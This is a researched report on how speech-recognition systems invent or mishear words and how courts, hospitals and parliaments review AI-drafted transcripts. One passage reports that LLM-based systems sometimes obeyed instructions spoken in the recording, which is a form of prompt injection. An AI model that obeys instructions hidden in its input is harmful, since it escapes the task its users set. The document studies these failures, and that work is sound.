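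The researchers counted insertions, which are words the systems added, and sorted them into loops, small grammatical words and new content. They also blanked out 30% of the sound in some recordings to see what each system would write in the gaps. The table shows insertions per 100 words of the reference transcript for two accents. It also shows the total number of insertions after the blanking, which used a different set of recordings.

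| System | Insertions, US accent | Insertions, Indian accent | Total insertions with 30% of the sound blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper small | 1.9 | 3.2 | 51,797 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 1.0 | 9.6 | 10,365 |
| Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1,353 |
| Canary-Qwen 2.5B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 4,552 |
| Granite-Speech 2B | 0.7 | 0.8 | 7,689 |
| Granite-Speech 8B | 1.7 | 3.1 | 10,187 |

Four of the five systems use large language models as decoders, and these mostly added fewer words than Whisper. The size of the language model explained less than how strongly each system compresses the audio before passing it to the decoder. Qwen compresses it least and Granite most. Under blanking, about half of Granite's insertions were loops, compared with 3% of Qwen's. The researchers cannot fully separate the effect of compression from differences in training data, and five systems from three product families are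 too few to settle the question.

Insertion counts also miss some invented text, because when a system guesses at a blanked-out word, the guess replaces a real word and counts as a substitution. Qwen's error rate under blanking was still 34%, so it got many words wrong without adding extra ones.

Large-v3's result for Indian accents also needs careful interpretation. Of its 495 insertions, 43% were loops such as "the 1st day of the 1st day of", which any reader would notice, and 9% were new content. The model transcribed "Perhaps you should just grow sea monkeys" as "perhaps we should just go and see what happens". A few very bad recordings account for much of the total, and the margin of error for these speakers' overall error rate runs from 9% to 44%.

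The speakers most affected can change with recording conditions. Inserting long silences into the recordings lowered large-v3's insertion rate for Indian accents from 9.6% to 2.6% but raised the rate for speakers from England from 0.8% to 22.1%. Differences between ethnic groups were smaller. Whisper, Qwen and Canary-Qwen inserted more words for Black speakers than for white speakers, while the two Granite systems inserted more for white speakers. A court that tests a system only on clean recordings therefore can't tell whose testimony the system will add words to when the room is noisy or a witness hesitates.

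Speech recognition systems built on large language models also fail in new ways. *Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR* (2026) collects cases in which a system translated a passage instead of transcribing it, or obeyed an instruction spoken in the recording. The recordings were chosen because the systems had failed on them, so they don't show how often this happens.

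### How a low error rate hides invention

Word error rate counts an invented word like any other mistake. If a system invents a fifteen-word confession in a 9,000-word transcript of an hour's testimony, the rate rises by less than 0.2 percentage points. After adjusting for differences between speakers and recordings, Mei and colleagues found that Whisper had a lower error rate than Amazon, AssemblyAI and Microsoft, but it was the only service they tested that invented text.

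Atwany and colleagues measured hallucination separately, as the share of clips containing at least one. Their results for Whisper large-v3 include:

| Recordings | Word error rate | Clips with hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks | 2.2% | 0.3% |
| Medical consultations | 19.2% | 4.5% |
| Meetings | 23.4% | 10.1% |
| US Supreme Court | 18.8% | 15.4% |

The Supreme Court recordings and the medical consultations had similar word error rates, but the court recordings had more than three times as many clips with hallucinations. The 15.4% hallucination rate probably overstates how often the system invented text. A language model classified the clips by comparing texts, without the audio, and it agreed with human judges only 60% of the time. It also found hallucinations in 14.8% of the court clips transcribed by a system with no text-predicting decoder, which suggests that it counted some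 badly misheard speech as hallucination.

Barański and colleagues had human annotators listen to earnings-call recordings and found invented text in clips with error rates as low as 6.25%, or one wrong word in sixteen.

### Remedies and what they miss

Removing silence before transcription works well against the most common cause of invented text. In the 2025 experiments on added sounds, a speech detector called Silero cut the rate of detectable inventions from 21.3% to 0.2% and the word error rate from 105% to 8%. An older detector only cut the rate of inventions to 12.5%. Detectable inventions were loops and phrases from a list of known hallucinations, so others went uncounted. Removing silence also doesn't help when someone is speaking unclearly. Annotators had removed every earnings-call clip without speech, and the systems still invented text in the rest.

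Deleting known invented phrases after transcription takes fewer resources, but the list of phrases to delete has to leave out expressions that people really use. It therefore omits "thank you", the most common invented phrase.

Developers can also retrain a system to write nothing when nobody is speaking. A Malaysian version of Whisper trained with non-speech audio wrote words for only 17% of Zolkepli's silent clips, but it recovered just 41% of the short phrases spoken in the test recordings, compared with 70% for the original. It also wrote nothing for 58% of clips containing repeated speech, which would be a serious fault when a witness answers "no, no, no". Zolkepli then trained Whisper on both silence and computer-generated speech containing the phrases that Whisper tends to invent. This cut the rate of invented text on silent clips to 2.4% and raised recovery of spoken phrases to 83%,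 but the new version still wrote words for 48% of real recordings without a voice. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) describes adjusting the system's internal signals instead, which reduced the rate of invented text on non-speech audio from 87% to 27%.

Comparing transcripts from two systems shows where they differ, and a person can then check those passages against the recording. Koenecke and colleagues compared two runs of one system in much the same way. The method fails when both systems invent the same words, which often happens with short words and phrases. In the earnings-call study, all seven systems invented "okay", "yeah" and "thank you", and six invented "yes". An invented "yes" after a lawyer's question would be a serious error, and two systems might well both make it.

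Confidence scores are not a reliable way to detect invented text. Whisper calculates how probable its own text is, how repetitive it is and how likely it is that nobody was speaking. Jasiński, Barański and colleagues (2026), in *From Text Metrics to Model Internals*, trained a detector on these three values. It scored 23.6% on a scale where 100% means finding every invention without a false alarm. Whisper often assigns a high probability to text it has invented.

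A detector that uses the decoder's internal signals did much better. It found about two thirds of the clips with inventions, but roughly four in ten of its warnings were false. The researchers also tried two detectors that used a correct transcript, which nobody has for a new hearing. All three missed the same 12% of cases, nearly all of them single added words such as "was".

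## What human reviewers miss when they correct a transcript

Automatic checks leave many errors in a transcript, so institutions rely on a person to check it before anyone uses it. Some errors are hard to catch because they read naturally and sound almost like the real words. Seeing a wrong word on the page can also change what a reviewer hears.

### Errors that look and sound right

Harrington and colleagues classified the errors in their recordings from Bradford and Leicester partly by how hard a reviewer would find them. They used about five minutes of conversation from each of the thirteen men, who were aged 19 to 29. Nine of the men came from a Punjabi language background. The researchers cut out the other person's voice, so the software did not have to distinguish between speakers. All three researchers corrected the software's output in turn to make the reference transcript.

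They counted a misheard phrase as one substitution even when it covered several words. When "summer's" became "some of us", for example, they counted one error where the standard word error rate would count three. They then judged whether each substitution kept the speaker's meaning and made sense in context, and how much it sounded like the real words.

The software made 1,341 errors, affecting about 10% of the content. Substitutions made up 59% of them, deletions 37% and insertions 4%. Of the substitutions, 88.5% lost the original meaning, though sometimes the change was slight, as when "I didn't know that" became "I don't know that".

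About half of the substitutions made no sense in context. A reader would probably notice "You sport less time", which the software wrote for "You support Leicester". Other errors read naturally, such as "It's just the way you live" for "It's just where you live", and "When did you come in?" for "When's he coming?" In 26.5% of all substitutions, the new words made sense and sounded like what the speaker had said, but changed the meaning.

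About 790 of the 1,341 errors were substitutions, and 26.5% of those is about 210. The recordings last about 65 minutes in total, so a reviewer playing them at normal speed would come across about three of those 210 errors a minute.

Names and pronouns were a particular problem. The software transcribed "Bradford" correctly 12 times out of 16, and its errors included "Brazil" and "profile". A reviewer who has seen the name spelled correctly on one page may not suspect that "Brazil" on the next page is the same place. In 17 cases the software got a pronoun wrong in an otherwise correct passage, for example by writing "both of you" instead of "both of us". In a police interview, that could change who appears to have taken part in an offence.

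Deletions are harder to spot because the transcript may show no gap. At one point the software skipped eleven seconds of speech, about 50 words.

The sample is small and covers only young men from two English cities, recorded clearly and transcribed by one system, which has since had a new version. A real interview has overlapping voices and worse sound, so its error rate would probably be higher. The judgements about meaning and sense are partly subjective. The error count may also be too low, because the researchers made the reference transcript by correcting the software's draft, and any error they overlooked would have counted as correct. They write that they missed several errors in the early rounds, despite their training in phonetics, and needed several drafts of each transcript.

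### Priming

One possible reason is priming, in which reading a suggested text changes what a listener hears. The clearest evidence comes from a New Zealand murder case. In 1994 David Bain phoned the emergency services to report finding his family dead. He was convicted of their murders but retried in 2009. While preparing the recording of the call for the retrial, a police officer thought he heard "I shot the prick" in four seconds of heavy breathing. Phonetics experts on both sides agreed that he had misheard. The court had the passage removed, and the jury acquitted Bain.

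Fraser and Kinoshita (2021), in *Injustice Arising from the Unnoticed Power of Priming*, played 50 students a 15-second extract of the call, which they could replay as often as they liked. Before the students were given any suggestion of what the four seconds contained, none heard "I shot the prick", about a third heard "I can't breathe", and 38% heard no words.

The researchers then told half the students that some people heard "I shot the prick". About half this group accepted it, nearly all of them with some confidence. All but one of those who accepted it changed their minds moments later, when the researchers suggested "I can't breathe". The other 25 students got the suggestions in the opposite order, and 84% of them accepted "I can't breathe". About half then accepted "I shot the prick".

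The false phrase also made the more plausible one harder to hear, since only 68% of listeners accepted "I can't breathe" when it came second. This is a problem for courts that give a jury two competing transcripts and expect it to pick the better one. In an earlier experiment, 190 people heard the same call and were also told the story of the murders. Many kept hearing the false phrase after seeing evidence that it was wrong, and it affected their verdicts.

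Fraser and Kinoshita explain that listeners construct words partly from the sound and partly from what they expect, and that they depend more on expectation when the sound is less distinct. These expectations need not come from a written text. Harrington's *Written evidence (POL0002)*, a submission to a House of Lords committee, describes a recording that police believed was about drug weights. An independent expert transcript showed that the speakers were talking about how much they could lift in the gym.

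Speech recognition software can supply suggestions of this kind. When Harrington and colleagues could not make out what a speaker had said, the software usually produced text anyway. A reviewer who listens to such a passage while looking at the software's guess is in much the same position as the students after the first suggestion.

The priming experiments used a single, very indistinct passage, so they probably overstate the effect on clear speech. Harrington and colleagues call for more testing of whether automatic transcripts prime the people who check them. The errors that Harrington and colleagues missed themselves might be due to priming or to ordinary inattention.

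### Reading with and without the recording

Someone reviewing only the text can notice errors that make no sense. In Harrington and colleagues' data, these are about half of the substitutions, or roughly 390 of all 1,341 errors. Some deletions also leave a broken sentence, as when "haven't had the thrill of putting lights on" became "haven't had the". Most of the remaining errors would be hard to notice from the text alone. Even when reviewers notice an error, they may not be able to correct it without the recording. A reader may well suspect "good monkey", but needs the recording to find out that the speaker said "Gurmukhi", a script used for Punjabi.

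Listening while reading helps, but a single pass leaves many errors. In *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces*, Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025) asked 36 native German speakers to correct Whisper transcripts, with error rates of about 6%, of three short recordings. Each recording played only once, and the participants made corrections as they listened. They reduced the word error rate by 47% on average. They still rated the quality of the transcripts at 5.9 out of 7, so a reviewer's satisfaction with a transcript is weak evidence that it is accurate. Reviewers who can stop and replay the recording should do better.

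Kuhn and colleagues also tested underlining the words that the software was unsure about, an aid that many transcription products could offer. It made no significant difference. Participants reduced the error rate by 48% with a moderate number of words underlined and by 45% with many underlined. The researchers had already checked the confidence scores of nine systems and found that, even with the best cut-off for each transcript, only about half of the flagged words were wrong and about half of the errors went unflagged. A missing word has no score, so the software cannot underline it.

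In July 2026 Harrington and James Tompkinson presented a pilot study at a conference on investigative interviewing in Leuven. According to a summary by Harrington and colleagues, reviewers did not consistently find every error even with good audio, and fewer than half corrected the wrong place names and pronouns. The summary does not give the number of participants or the share of all errors they caught, so it shows which errors are hard to catch but not how good reviewers are overall.

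Harrington's evidence to the Lords committee describes an experiment at York, possibly the same one. The software had written "Yeah I know" where the speaker said "But yeah, no", and only 40% of participants corrected it. In an interview, that error could turn a denial into an admission.

The reviewer's attitude toward AI may matter too. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) tested people checking tables that AI had filled in, a different task from checking a transcript. It reports a weak tendency to overlook errors, which saved the checkers work. People with a more negative view of AI made more corrections, but they also changed more entries that were already right.

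### Professional and trained reviewers

The best published results come from hospitals. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) followed 217 notes that doctors dictated at two American health organisations in 2016. Medical transcriptionists corrected the software's text, and the doctor then reviewed and signed it.

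| Stage | Error rate | Notes with any error | Notes with a clinically significant error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software's text | 7.4% | 96% | 64% |
| After the transcriptionist | 0.4% | 58% | 15% |
| After the doctor signed | 0.3% | 42% | 8% |

The transcriptionists removed about 94% of the errors, twice the share that Kuhn and colleagues' participants removed in one pass. They were professionals, and the task was easier than transcribing a hearing. A doctor dictating a note speaks alone and intends someone to write the words down. The doctor who signs the note also knows what it should say, but a clerk checking a witness's testimony does not.

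The true error rates were probably somewhat higher than the researchers measured. They prepared the version they checked against by listening to the dictation with the transcriptionist's version as a reference, so they may have missed some of the same errors. On a subset of 33 notes, the two people marking errors each missed about 22% of the errors the other found. One prescription for oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, lost the instruction to take it only as needed, and neither the transcriptionist nor the doctor restored it.

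A draft may also help people with little experience of transcription. In *Is Semi-Automatic Transcription Useful in Corpus Creation?*, Simonotti, Pannitto and colleagues (2026) had eleven interns each transcribe one recording of an Italian conversation or interview from scratch and later correct Whisper's draft of another. Measured against an expert's transcript, seven had a lower error rate when correcting the draft, and the average fell from 25.6% to 22.1%. The three who had never transcribed before all improved, by about 7 to 10 percentage points. The rates are high partly because the conversations were informal and often had overlapping speech. Only one intern worked on the same type of conversation both times, so part of the difference may come from the recordings.

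The interns always corrected Whisper's invented words and other obvious nonsense, such as "supernano" ("super dwarf") where the speaker had said "adesso prendiamo" ("now we take"). They seemed more willing to accept plausible mishearings, such as "ovunque" ("everywhere") for "comunque" ("anyway"). People transcribing from scratch differed from Whisper on such words more often, and the researchers suggest that seeing Whisper's text may have primed the interns to accept them.

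### Transcribing afresh and checking samples

The surest protection against priming is to have someone transcribe the recording without seeing the draft. Fraser and Kinoshita argue that reviewing an unreliable police transcript of indistinct audio cannot make it reliable, even if the reviewer is an expert. Forensic experts therefore make several drafts and, where possible, use at least two transcribers. According to Harrington, they typically start with no information about the case and receive relevant details later, usually after several drafts.

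Developers of speech recognition use a similar procedure for their test data. In *Toward Fairness in Speech Recognition* (2022), three people independently transcribed each utterance. A version that at least two of them produced became the final transcript. If all three differed, a fourth person listened and chose one or wrote another. A court could use the software's draft as one of the versions if the human transcriber did not see it first. As with two automatic systems, someone could then replay the passages where the versions differ, though this would miss errors that appear in both.

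A second full check also helps. *Disfluencies and Human Speech Transcription Errors* (2019) describes a project in which researchers corrected existing human transcripts of conversations, reducing the estimated error rate from about 10% to 2%. Some corrections reflected a change in transcription rules, so the real improvement was probably smaller.

Checking a sample costs less and can tell an institution how good its reviewers are, but it leaves most of the errors in the record. If a reviewer corrected half of the 210 plausible errors in Harrington and colleagues' recordings, 105 would remain, or about 1.6 a minute. A second person who transcribed five randomly chosen minutes afresh would find about eight of them on average, enough to show that the review was not working. But if an hour-long transcript contained a single reversed answer, a five-minute sample would have only about a one in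 twelve chance of including it.

Institutions can also test reviewers before they start. *A Recorded Debating Dataset* (2017) reports scoring candidates against agreed transcripts and accepting nine whose work was at least 98% accurate.

### Time and cost

Review makes economic sense only if it takes less time than transcribing from scratch. In work on the debating dataset, starting from an automatic draft could halve the time at similar quality. But Simonotti and colleagues cite a larger study from 2024 in which correcting a draft took about as long as transcribing manually. According to their own statistical model, the eleven interns worked faster with drafts. But the progress logs show that in their two-hour sessions the interns covered less audio with drafts, 45 minutes in total compared with 54 from scratch, partly because they first had to divide each draft between the speakers.

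Fong, Borsky and colleagues (2018), in *Manual Post-editing of Automatically Transcribed Speeches from the Icelandic Parliament*, timed editors preparing 239 speeches for publication. The editors took longer with automatic drafts than with transcripts typed by people. The researchers estimated that even a perfect draft would save the editors only about 4% of their time, because they spent most of it working through the text, not fixing errors. The main saving would come from no longer needing the typist. Speech recognition has improved greatly since 2018, but an editor still has to read and listen to the whole speech.

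For languages with little training data, review can be very slow. In *Cost Analysis of Human-corrected Transcription for Predominately Oral Languages*, Diarra, Coulibaly and Leventhal (2025) had ten native speakers correct automatic transcripts of 53 hours of Bambara speech, a language of Mali.

| Task | Hours of work per hour of recording |
|---|---|
| Correcting in one pass without replay (Kuhn and colleagues) | 1 |
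| Editing typed Icelandic speeches (Fong and colleagues) | 2.7 |
| Editing automatic drafts of Icelandic speeches (Fong and colleagues) | 3.3 |
| Transcribing from scratch, general estimate (Harrington and colleagues) | 4 to 10 |
| Transcribing Italian conversation from scratch, with pauses and intonation marked (Simonotti and colleagues) | 24 |
| Correcting automatic drafts to the same standard (Simonotti and colleagues) | 30 |
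| Correcting automatic drafts in Bambara (Diarra and colleagues) | about 30 |
| Expert transcription of indistinct evidence (Harrington) | 60 to 100 |

The tasks differ too much to rank strictly, but the comparison shows why review appeals to institutions with many hours of clear speech in a major language. Review that takes three hours per hour of recording is less work than most full transcription. A reviewer who spends less than about one hour per hour of recording cannot have listened to all of it at normal speed.

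Simonotti and colleagues cite a 2016 finding that transcribing from scratch becomes more efficient than correcting a draft once the draft's word error rate passes 30%. The commercial systems that Koenecke and colleagues tested in 2020 had error rates above 30% for Black speakers and well below 30% for white speakers. A court that has reviewers correct an AI draft of every recording could therefore save time on some witnesses and lose it on others.

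Human transcripts also contain errors. Simonotti and colleagues cite estimates of 3% to 10%, depending on the speech and the time available. If a reviewer removes half the errors from a draft with a 6% error rate, the remaining 3% matches the best of those human transcripts. But the errors left after review are more likely to read naturally, so a judge or lawyer who sees only the finished transcript is less likely to question them.

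## Parliamentary reports drafted by speech recognition

Parliamentary speech is easier for software to transcribe than speech in most other institutions. Members speak into microphones, usually one at a time, and staff know who they are. Most parliaments also employed reporters and editors long before they adopted speech recognition, so they have people to correct the drafts. The Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), the international organisation of national parliaments, collects descriptions of these systems from the parliaments that run them. The descriptions set out how the systems should work, so they are better evidence of procedure than of results.

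### From the microphone to the published report

Canada's House of Commons described its transcription procedure in the IPU's *Automated speech recognition to support the transcription of parliamentary proceedings* (2024). While a member speaks, an officer logs the speaker's name and whether the speech is in English or French. The House's information system sends the recording and the log to speech recognition software and stores the draft. An editor then corrects the draft of one segment of the meeting against the audio and passes it to the next stage. If the software breaks down, the editor transcribes the segment from the recording by hand.

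The House warns that the software may invent text that seems correct, use American spellings, or have trouble with particular names and ridings (constituencies). A person makes the log, so a badly timed entry may put a few words into the wrong segment.

Identifying the speaker is often the hardest technical problem, according to the IPU's *AI transcription in parliaments* (2025), a guide for small and medium-sized parliaments. Logging speakers by hand, as Canada does, is the most accurate method but needs dedicated staff. Bahrain and Brazil use software that learns members' voices from samples, but such software can confuse people who sound alike. The guide lists Estonia among the parliaments that log speakers by hand, but Ahto Saks, the Estonian parliament's administrative director, told the IPU that the parliament's system recognises more than 200 people.

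Other parliaments follow similar steps. In Italy's Chamber of Deputies, staff correct segments of about five minutes each, join them and review the whole text before publication, according to the IPU's *Semi-automated production of verbatim reports of sittings using automatic speech recognition* (2024). The Italian description lists dialects and new words as problems. During the pandemic, for example, members constantly said "COVID-19", which was not in the software's training data.

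Estonia's system, HANS, transcribes ten-minute clips. According to the IPU's *AI-powered verbatim records system (HANS)* (2024), HANS adds punctuation, speakers' names, agenda items and links to the votes and the video. Editors correct the text, and HANS then publishes it on the parliament's website. For committees, officials correct the transcript and use it to write the minutes. Staff can also produce a transcript without speech recognition.

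The IPU's guide recommends that trained editors check the text against the recording and that a senior editor then do the same. It is unclear from the Estonian and Italian descriptions whether reviewers listen to the recording. Reviewers who read only the text would miss many errors.

Paul Hood, head of publishing at the UK House of Commons, explains in *The record that cannot fail* that Hansard must be online within three hours of the end of a sitting and ready to print before 6 a.m. Reporters start transcribing soon after business begins, and the production team checks, formats and indexes the text overnight. Reporters already use speech recognition, and another project in live testing also helps with transcription. Smith (2025), in *House of Commons*, answering for the commission that runs the House, likewise told members that the software supports Hansard's transcription. Neither Hood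 nor Smith explains how much of a speech the software drafts or how reporters correct it, so the Canadian procedure is much easier to judge from outside.

### Reasons for adopting it

Hansard had already tested off-the-shelf speech recognition products in the 1990s and early 2000s and given up at an early stage, according to *Hansard Technology* (Homer, 2020), written by Hansard's deputy editor at the time. Its 90 staff had meanwhile replaced shorthand with digital recordings, which left thousands of hours of speech with matching reports. These were a good basis for training software on the House's own debates, and a trial of a customised system followed. Homer, now the editor, tells Hood that he sees great potential in software that edits the text speech recognition produces, but he is cautious about automatic summaries. He says any AI tool must add no new risk to the integrity of the record.

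*AI for Parliamentary Transcriptions* (Frappier and Evraire, 2026) lists the Canadian House of Commons' criteria for choosing speech recognition software. One criterion was accurate transcription of both English and French from the original speech. A system limited to English would have to transcribe the interpreter whenever a member spoke French, so the transcript would record the interpreter's words. The House also wanted to be able to resubmit a segment when something failed, and to run the software on its own servers, partly because committees sometimes meet behind closed doors and recordings of those meetings should not leave the building.

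Frappier and Evraire report that House staff had hoped for faster transcripts and less manual work for every kind of proceeding. By April 2026 first drafts did arrive faster, but their quality varied, results differed between debates and committees, and editing still took a lot of effort. Members who mix English and French cause problems, as does the difference between spoken and written French.

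This agrees with the Icelandic timing study, in which editors spent longer on automatic drafts than on typed ones. Fong and colleagues estimated that editing the two would take equally long once the edit distance, a measure of how many words must change, fell to 12.6%. Current software can probably reach that on a clear speech, but perhaps not on a noisy committee hearing in two languages.

Elsewhere the main reason was a shortage of stenographers. The Estonian parliament's four stenographers, who were close to retirement, have all left, and Saks says young people do not want the work. Japan had the same problem much earlier. Its government stopped recruiting stenographers early this century, and the House of Representatives, the lower house of the parliament (the Diet), chose a system from Kyoto University, according to Kyoto University's *Automatic Speech Recognition (ASR) technology developed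 in Kyoto Univ* (2011). The house has used speech recognition since 2011, more than a decade longer than most of the other parliaments described here.

Barbados had a backlog of unpublished debates. Each stage of reporting had to wait for the one before, so a single absence could stop the work. Editors, some of them in other countries, now proofread speech recognition drafts online. The parliament cleared almost all of the backlog within ten months, according to the IPU's *Transforming Parliaments* (2025), a summary of a webinar presented by the parliament's IT manager and the company that provides the technology. The summary gives no error rate, which would have been useful because Barbadian English differs from the standard accents on which speech recognition does best.

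Portugal's parliament had too few staff to transcribe most of its committee meetings, but its speech recognition system now does so. Nascimento, Ferreira and Batista (2024), in *Automatic transcription system for parliamentary debates*, add that the system ended typing from scratch but made revision more demanding, because staff now have to find the software's mistakes. In Chile, staff worried about losing their jobs, and managers responded by stressing that editing was more interesting work. In Angola, former transcribers now do IT work.

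Small parliaments can now afford speech recognition. The IPU's guide estimates $20 to $150 per user per month for a cloud service and $5,000 to $15,000 to set up a local server. It advises local processing unless the cloud service meets strict security requirements or the material is public anyway. Angola's system runs entirely offline. Fiji and Barbados reported that using cloud services had improved their security, so the safer choice may depend on how good a parliament's IT department is.

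### Reported error rates

Neither Hood nor Frappier and Evraire give an error rate for the British or Canadian software. Italy measures success by time saved. The published figures come from people who built or run the systems:

| Parliament | Reported figure | Who reported it | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia, drafts | About 5% errors | Administrative director | No description of the test |
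| Estonia, live captions | Target of under 40% errors | The parliament | A target, with no measurement |
| Portugal | 1.7% to 11.3% word error rate | The system's developers, one of them on the parliament's staff | Eleven samples, about two hours of speech |
| Japan, lower house | 95% of characters correct | The system's developer | Leaves out added text |

The Portuguese study is the most informative because it reports results for each sample. The parliament first tried six commercial products, which had word error rates of 23% to 44%, and then built its own system on Whisper. The lowest error rate was for a speech that a member read from the rostrum, and the highest was for questions and answers in a committee of inquiry, the sample most like a court hearing.

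The word error rate also depended on the reference transcript. For a noisy, unscripted debate, it was 9.7%, but it fell to 4.5% when the comparison left out hesitations and repetitions, which Whisper tends to drop, as an editor would.

The system deletes the stray phrases that Whisper produces during long pauses. An earlier version also sometimes missed speech next to a silence, often when one speaker took over from another. The third version improved speech detection, but the study still found a few errors around interruptions and changes of speaker. The system also uses a list of parliamentary terms to replace known mistakes, and marks each replacement in blue so a reviewer can see it.

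After about seven months of use, 22 staff completed a survey, including everyone who transcribes debates. They gave the system 4.6 out of 5 for ease of use and 3.6 for accuracy, its lowest mark.

Japan's figure comes from *Quantitative Analysis of Editing in Transcription Process in Japanese and European Parliaments* (Kawahara, 2024). Kawahara's laboratory built the system. He compares each draft with the published record, so he needs no separate reference transcript and can track every year since 2011. The score stayed at about 91% until a new model raised it to 95% in 2020. Because the published record omits "um" and similar sounds, counting extra characters as errors would lower a draft's score for transcribing those sounds correctly. He therefore counts only wrong and missing characters, which means the system could invent a whole sentence without lowering its score.

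### What editors change on purpose

A difference between the recording and the official report may be an error or an editor's decision. Kawahara measured how common deliberate changes are by comparing official records with word-for-word transcripts made for research. In the samples studied, editors had changed 12.9% of the words in Japanese committee meetings from 2005 to 2007 and 20.5% of the words in English speeches in the European Parliament from 2007.

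| Change | Share of edits, Japan | Share of edits, European Parliament |
|---|---|---|
| Removing "um" and similar sounds | 46.7% | 11.6% |
| Removing repeated or restarted words | 9.4% | 11.0% |
| Removing words such as "OK" and "yes" | 18.4% | 1.8% |
| Removing other unneeded phrases | 3.0% | 16.8% |
| Correcting grammar | 7.5% | 20.1% |
| Replacing colloquial wording | 8.4% | 18.0% |
| Changing the order | 5.9% | 19.6% |

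The European sample was small, about 31,000 words, and English was not the native language of many of the speakers. Kawahara also points out that English requires subjects and prepositions that Japanese can leave out.

These edits suit a debate but could damage evidence. Apart from hesitations, "I think" was among the phrases the European editors removed most often, and changing "would" to "should" was one of their most common corrections. If a witness says "I think he had the keys", removing "I think" makes the witness sound certain. Trial transcripts in England and Wales must be 99.5% accurate, according to a minister's answer to a parliamentary question (Freer, 2024, *Law Reporting*). A report with a fifth of its words changed could not meet that standard, even if it was edited well.

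Parliaments set their own limits on editing. British Columbia follows the British "substantially verbatim" standard, according to the Legislative Assembly of British Columbia's *Hansard Publications and Guidelines for Corrections by Members* (2024). The Parliament of Australia tells its editors to stay closer to the exact words when the subject is politically sensitive.

Kawahara thinks editors should correct a member's obvious confusion of "million" and "billion" but doubts that they should fix wrong names or facts, since members are responsible for their own statements. He would leave a mistake in if it affected what other members said next.

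Speech recognition may also be changing the style of the reports. In Japan, the share of edits fell by 40% between 2007 and 2016. Kawahara thinks one reason is that reporters now start from a draft that contains nearly everything the speaker said, whereas with the old shorthand system they edited as they typed. Another is that the Diet broadcasts its meetings online, where anyone can compare the record with the video.

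Software that tidies speech as it transcribes would make errors harder to trace. If a draft already lacks a repeated phrase or "I think", the editor never gets to decide whether it mattered. A reader who later hears the phrase in the video cannot tell whether a person or a program removed it.

### Captions, transcripts and minutes without review

Some parliaments also publish text straight from the software. Estonia's parliament adds automatic captions to its live broadcasts so that deaf and hard-of-hearing people can follow them. The IPU's *AI-powered automated subtitling system* (2024) describes no review and explains that the captions contain more mistakes than the written record because the software has less time. Under the system's target, up to roughly 40% of words could be wrong. Fiji's parliament also broadcasts automatic captions. Barbados puts a live transcript on its website, along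 with AI summaries of its sessions. The IPU's account does not mention anyone checking either before publication.

An error in a live caption does less harm than one in the official report, provided that viewers know the captions are automatic and the parliament later publishes a corrected text. The risk is higher for committee meetings, which often have no full official report to replace the captions.

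Speech recognition is particularly weak on names. De Vos and Verberne (2023), in *Political corpus creation through automatic speech recognition on EU debates*, transcribed committee debates of the European Parliament for research. When a speaker nominated Claude Moraes as committee chair, the software wrote "clod morals". A reader would probably notice the error, but someone searching the transcripts for Moraes would not find the nomination.

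Unchecked AI text can also enter parliamentary records through minutes. British parliamentary officials often use Microsoft's Copilot chatbot to take minutes, Smith told members, and the House keeps no record of how they use it. Estonia is considering automatic summaries of committee meetings. Saks worries that if a member repeated a false statement 20 times, the summary might present it as true. He wants committee staff to review and edit every summary.

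People outside parliament also summarise official reports. Openparliament.ca republishes Canadian debates with AI summaries. A note above the summaries in its *House of Commons Hansard #212 of the 44th Parliament, 1st session* warns that they occasionally contain "total fabrications". Parliament does not control such summaries, but some people may never read the report itself.

None of the parliaments' accounts mentions a speech recognition error that appeared in a published official report. Editors may be catching nearly all such errors, or nobody may have looked for them in the published reports.

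### Corrections and the recording

The Speaker of the British House of Commons reminded members in 1998 that the editor of Hansard is responsible for its accuracy (reported in Hansard). In the House of Commons Procedure Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), Homer explained which changes he accepts from members. If a new member says that a constituent will turn 100 tomorrow when the birthday is the day after, he corrects it silently. He refuses if the slip was in a question that a minister has already answered, because the answer would no longer fit the question.

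These are mistakes by the speaker. A member whose words the software mistranscribed has a stronger claim to a correction, because the member did not say what the report shows. But if editors also fix transcription errors without noting the change, outsiders cannot count how many get through the first check.

Ministers who give wrong facts can publish a formal correction under rules the House approved in 2007, according to the House of Commons Procedure Committee's *Correcting the record*. Other members had no equivalent procedure when Homer gave evidence. He accepted that a non-expert would not understand the link from the original mistake to the correction.

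Committee witnesses may need corrections more than members do, because they are less likely to know the procedure and may have accents that the software handles badly. Under the Scottish Parliament's *Changes and corrections to the Official Report*, members and witnesses alike may ask for a review of the draft, and the editor decides. Neither may change the meaning of what they said if the report recorded it correctly.

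In Canada, members can suggest changes to the "blues", the unrevised transcript. The House of Commons of Canada's *Selected Decisions of Speaker Lucien Lamoureux 1966* describes how editors judge whether a suggestion is a real correction. The Speaker can also intervene. The House's *Rules of Debate / Miscellaneous* records that in 1995, after a complaint about remarks by the Deputy Prime Minister, the Speaker found several anomalies in Hansard and ordered a printed correction to restore the words actually spoken.

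That ruling put the spoken words first, but in 1984 the Speaker of Canada's House of Commons said that the House had yet to decide whether Hansard was the authoritative version of its debates. He was considering a report that differed from the electronic recording. The House's *Selected Decisions of Speaker Lloyd Francis 1984* quotes his statement and gives his finding that the editors had acted in good faith, though they might have slightly exceeded their authority. In a June 2024 ruling, available on openparliament.ca, the Speaker said that editors work independently of political pressure, but that when members complain, the Speaker must assess whether the report reflects the proceedings and can ask for a change.

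In Britain, the corrected bound volumes are the authoritative version and can be cited in legal matters, according to their publisher, TSO. The text can omit words that everyone heard. Feldman recounts that in January 2008 the Speaker had two remarks that members made from their seats removed from the permanent record.

People can still catch an error by checking the recording, if they can find the right moment in it. Japan's lower house has offered video since 2010, but some committee meetings last more than seven hours. *Video Retrieval System Using Automatic Speech Recognition for the Japanese Diet* (Masuyama, Kawahara and Matsuda, 2024) describes a public website that uses speech recognition to match the minutes to the video. Searching for a word brings up the passage and plays the matching video, so a reader can check the text in a minute or two.

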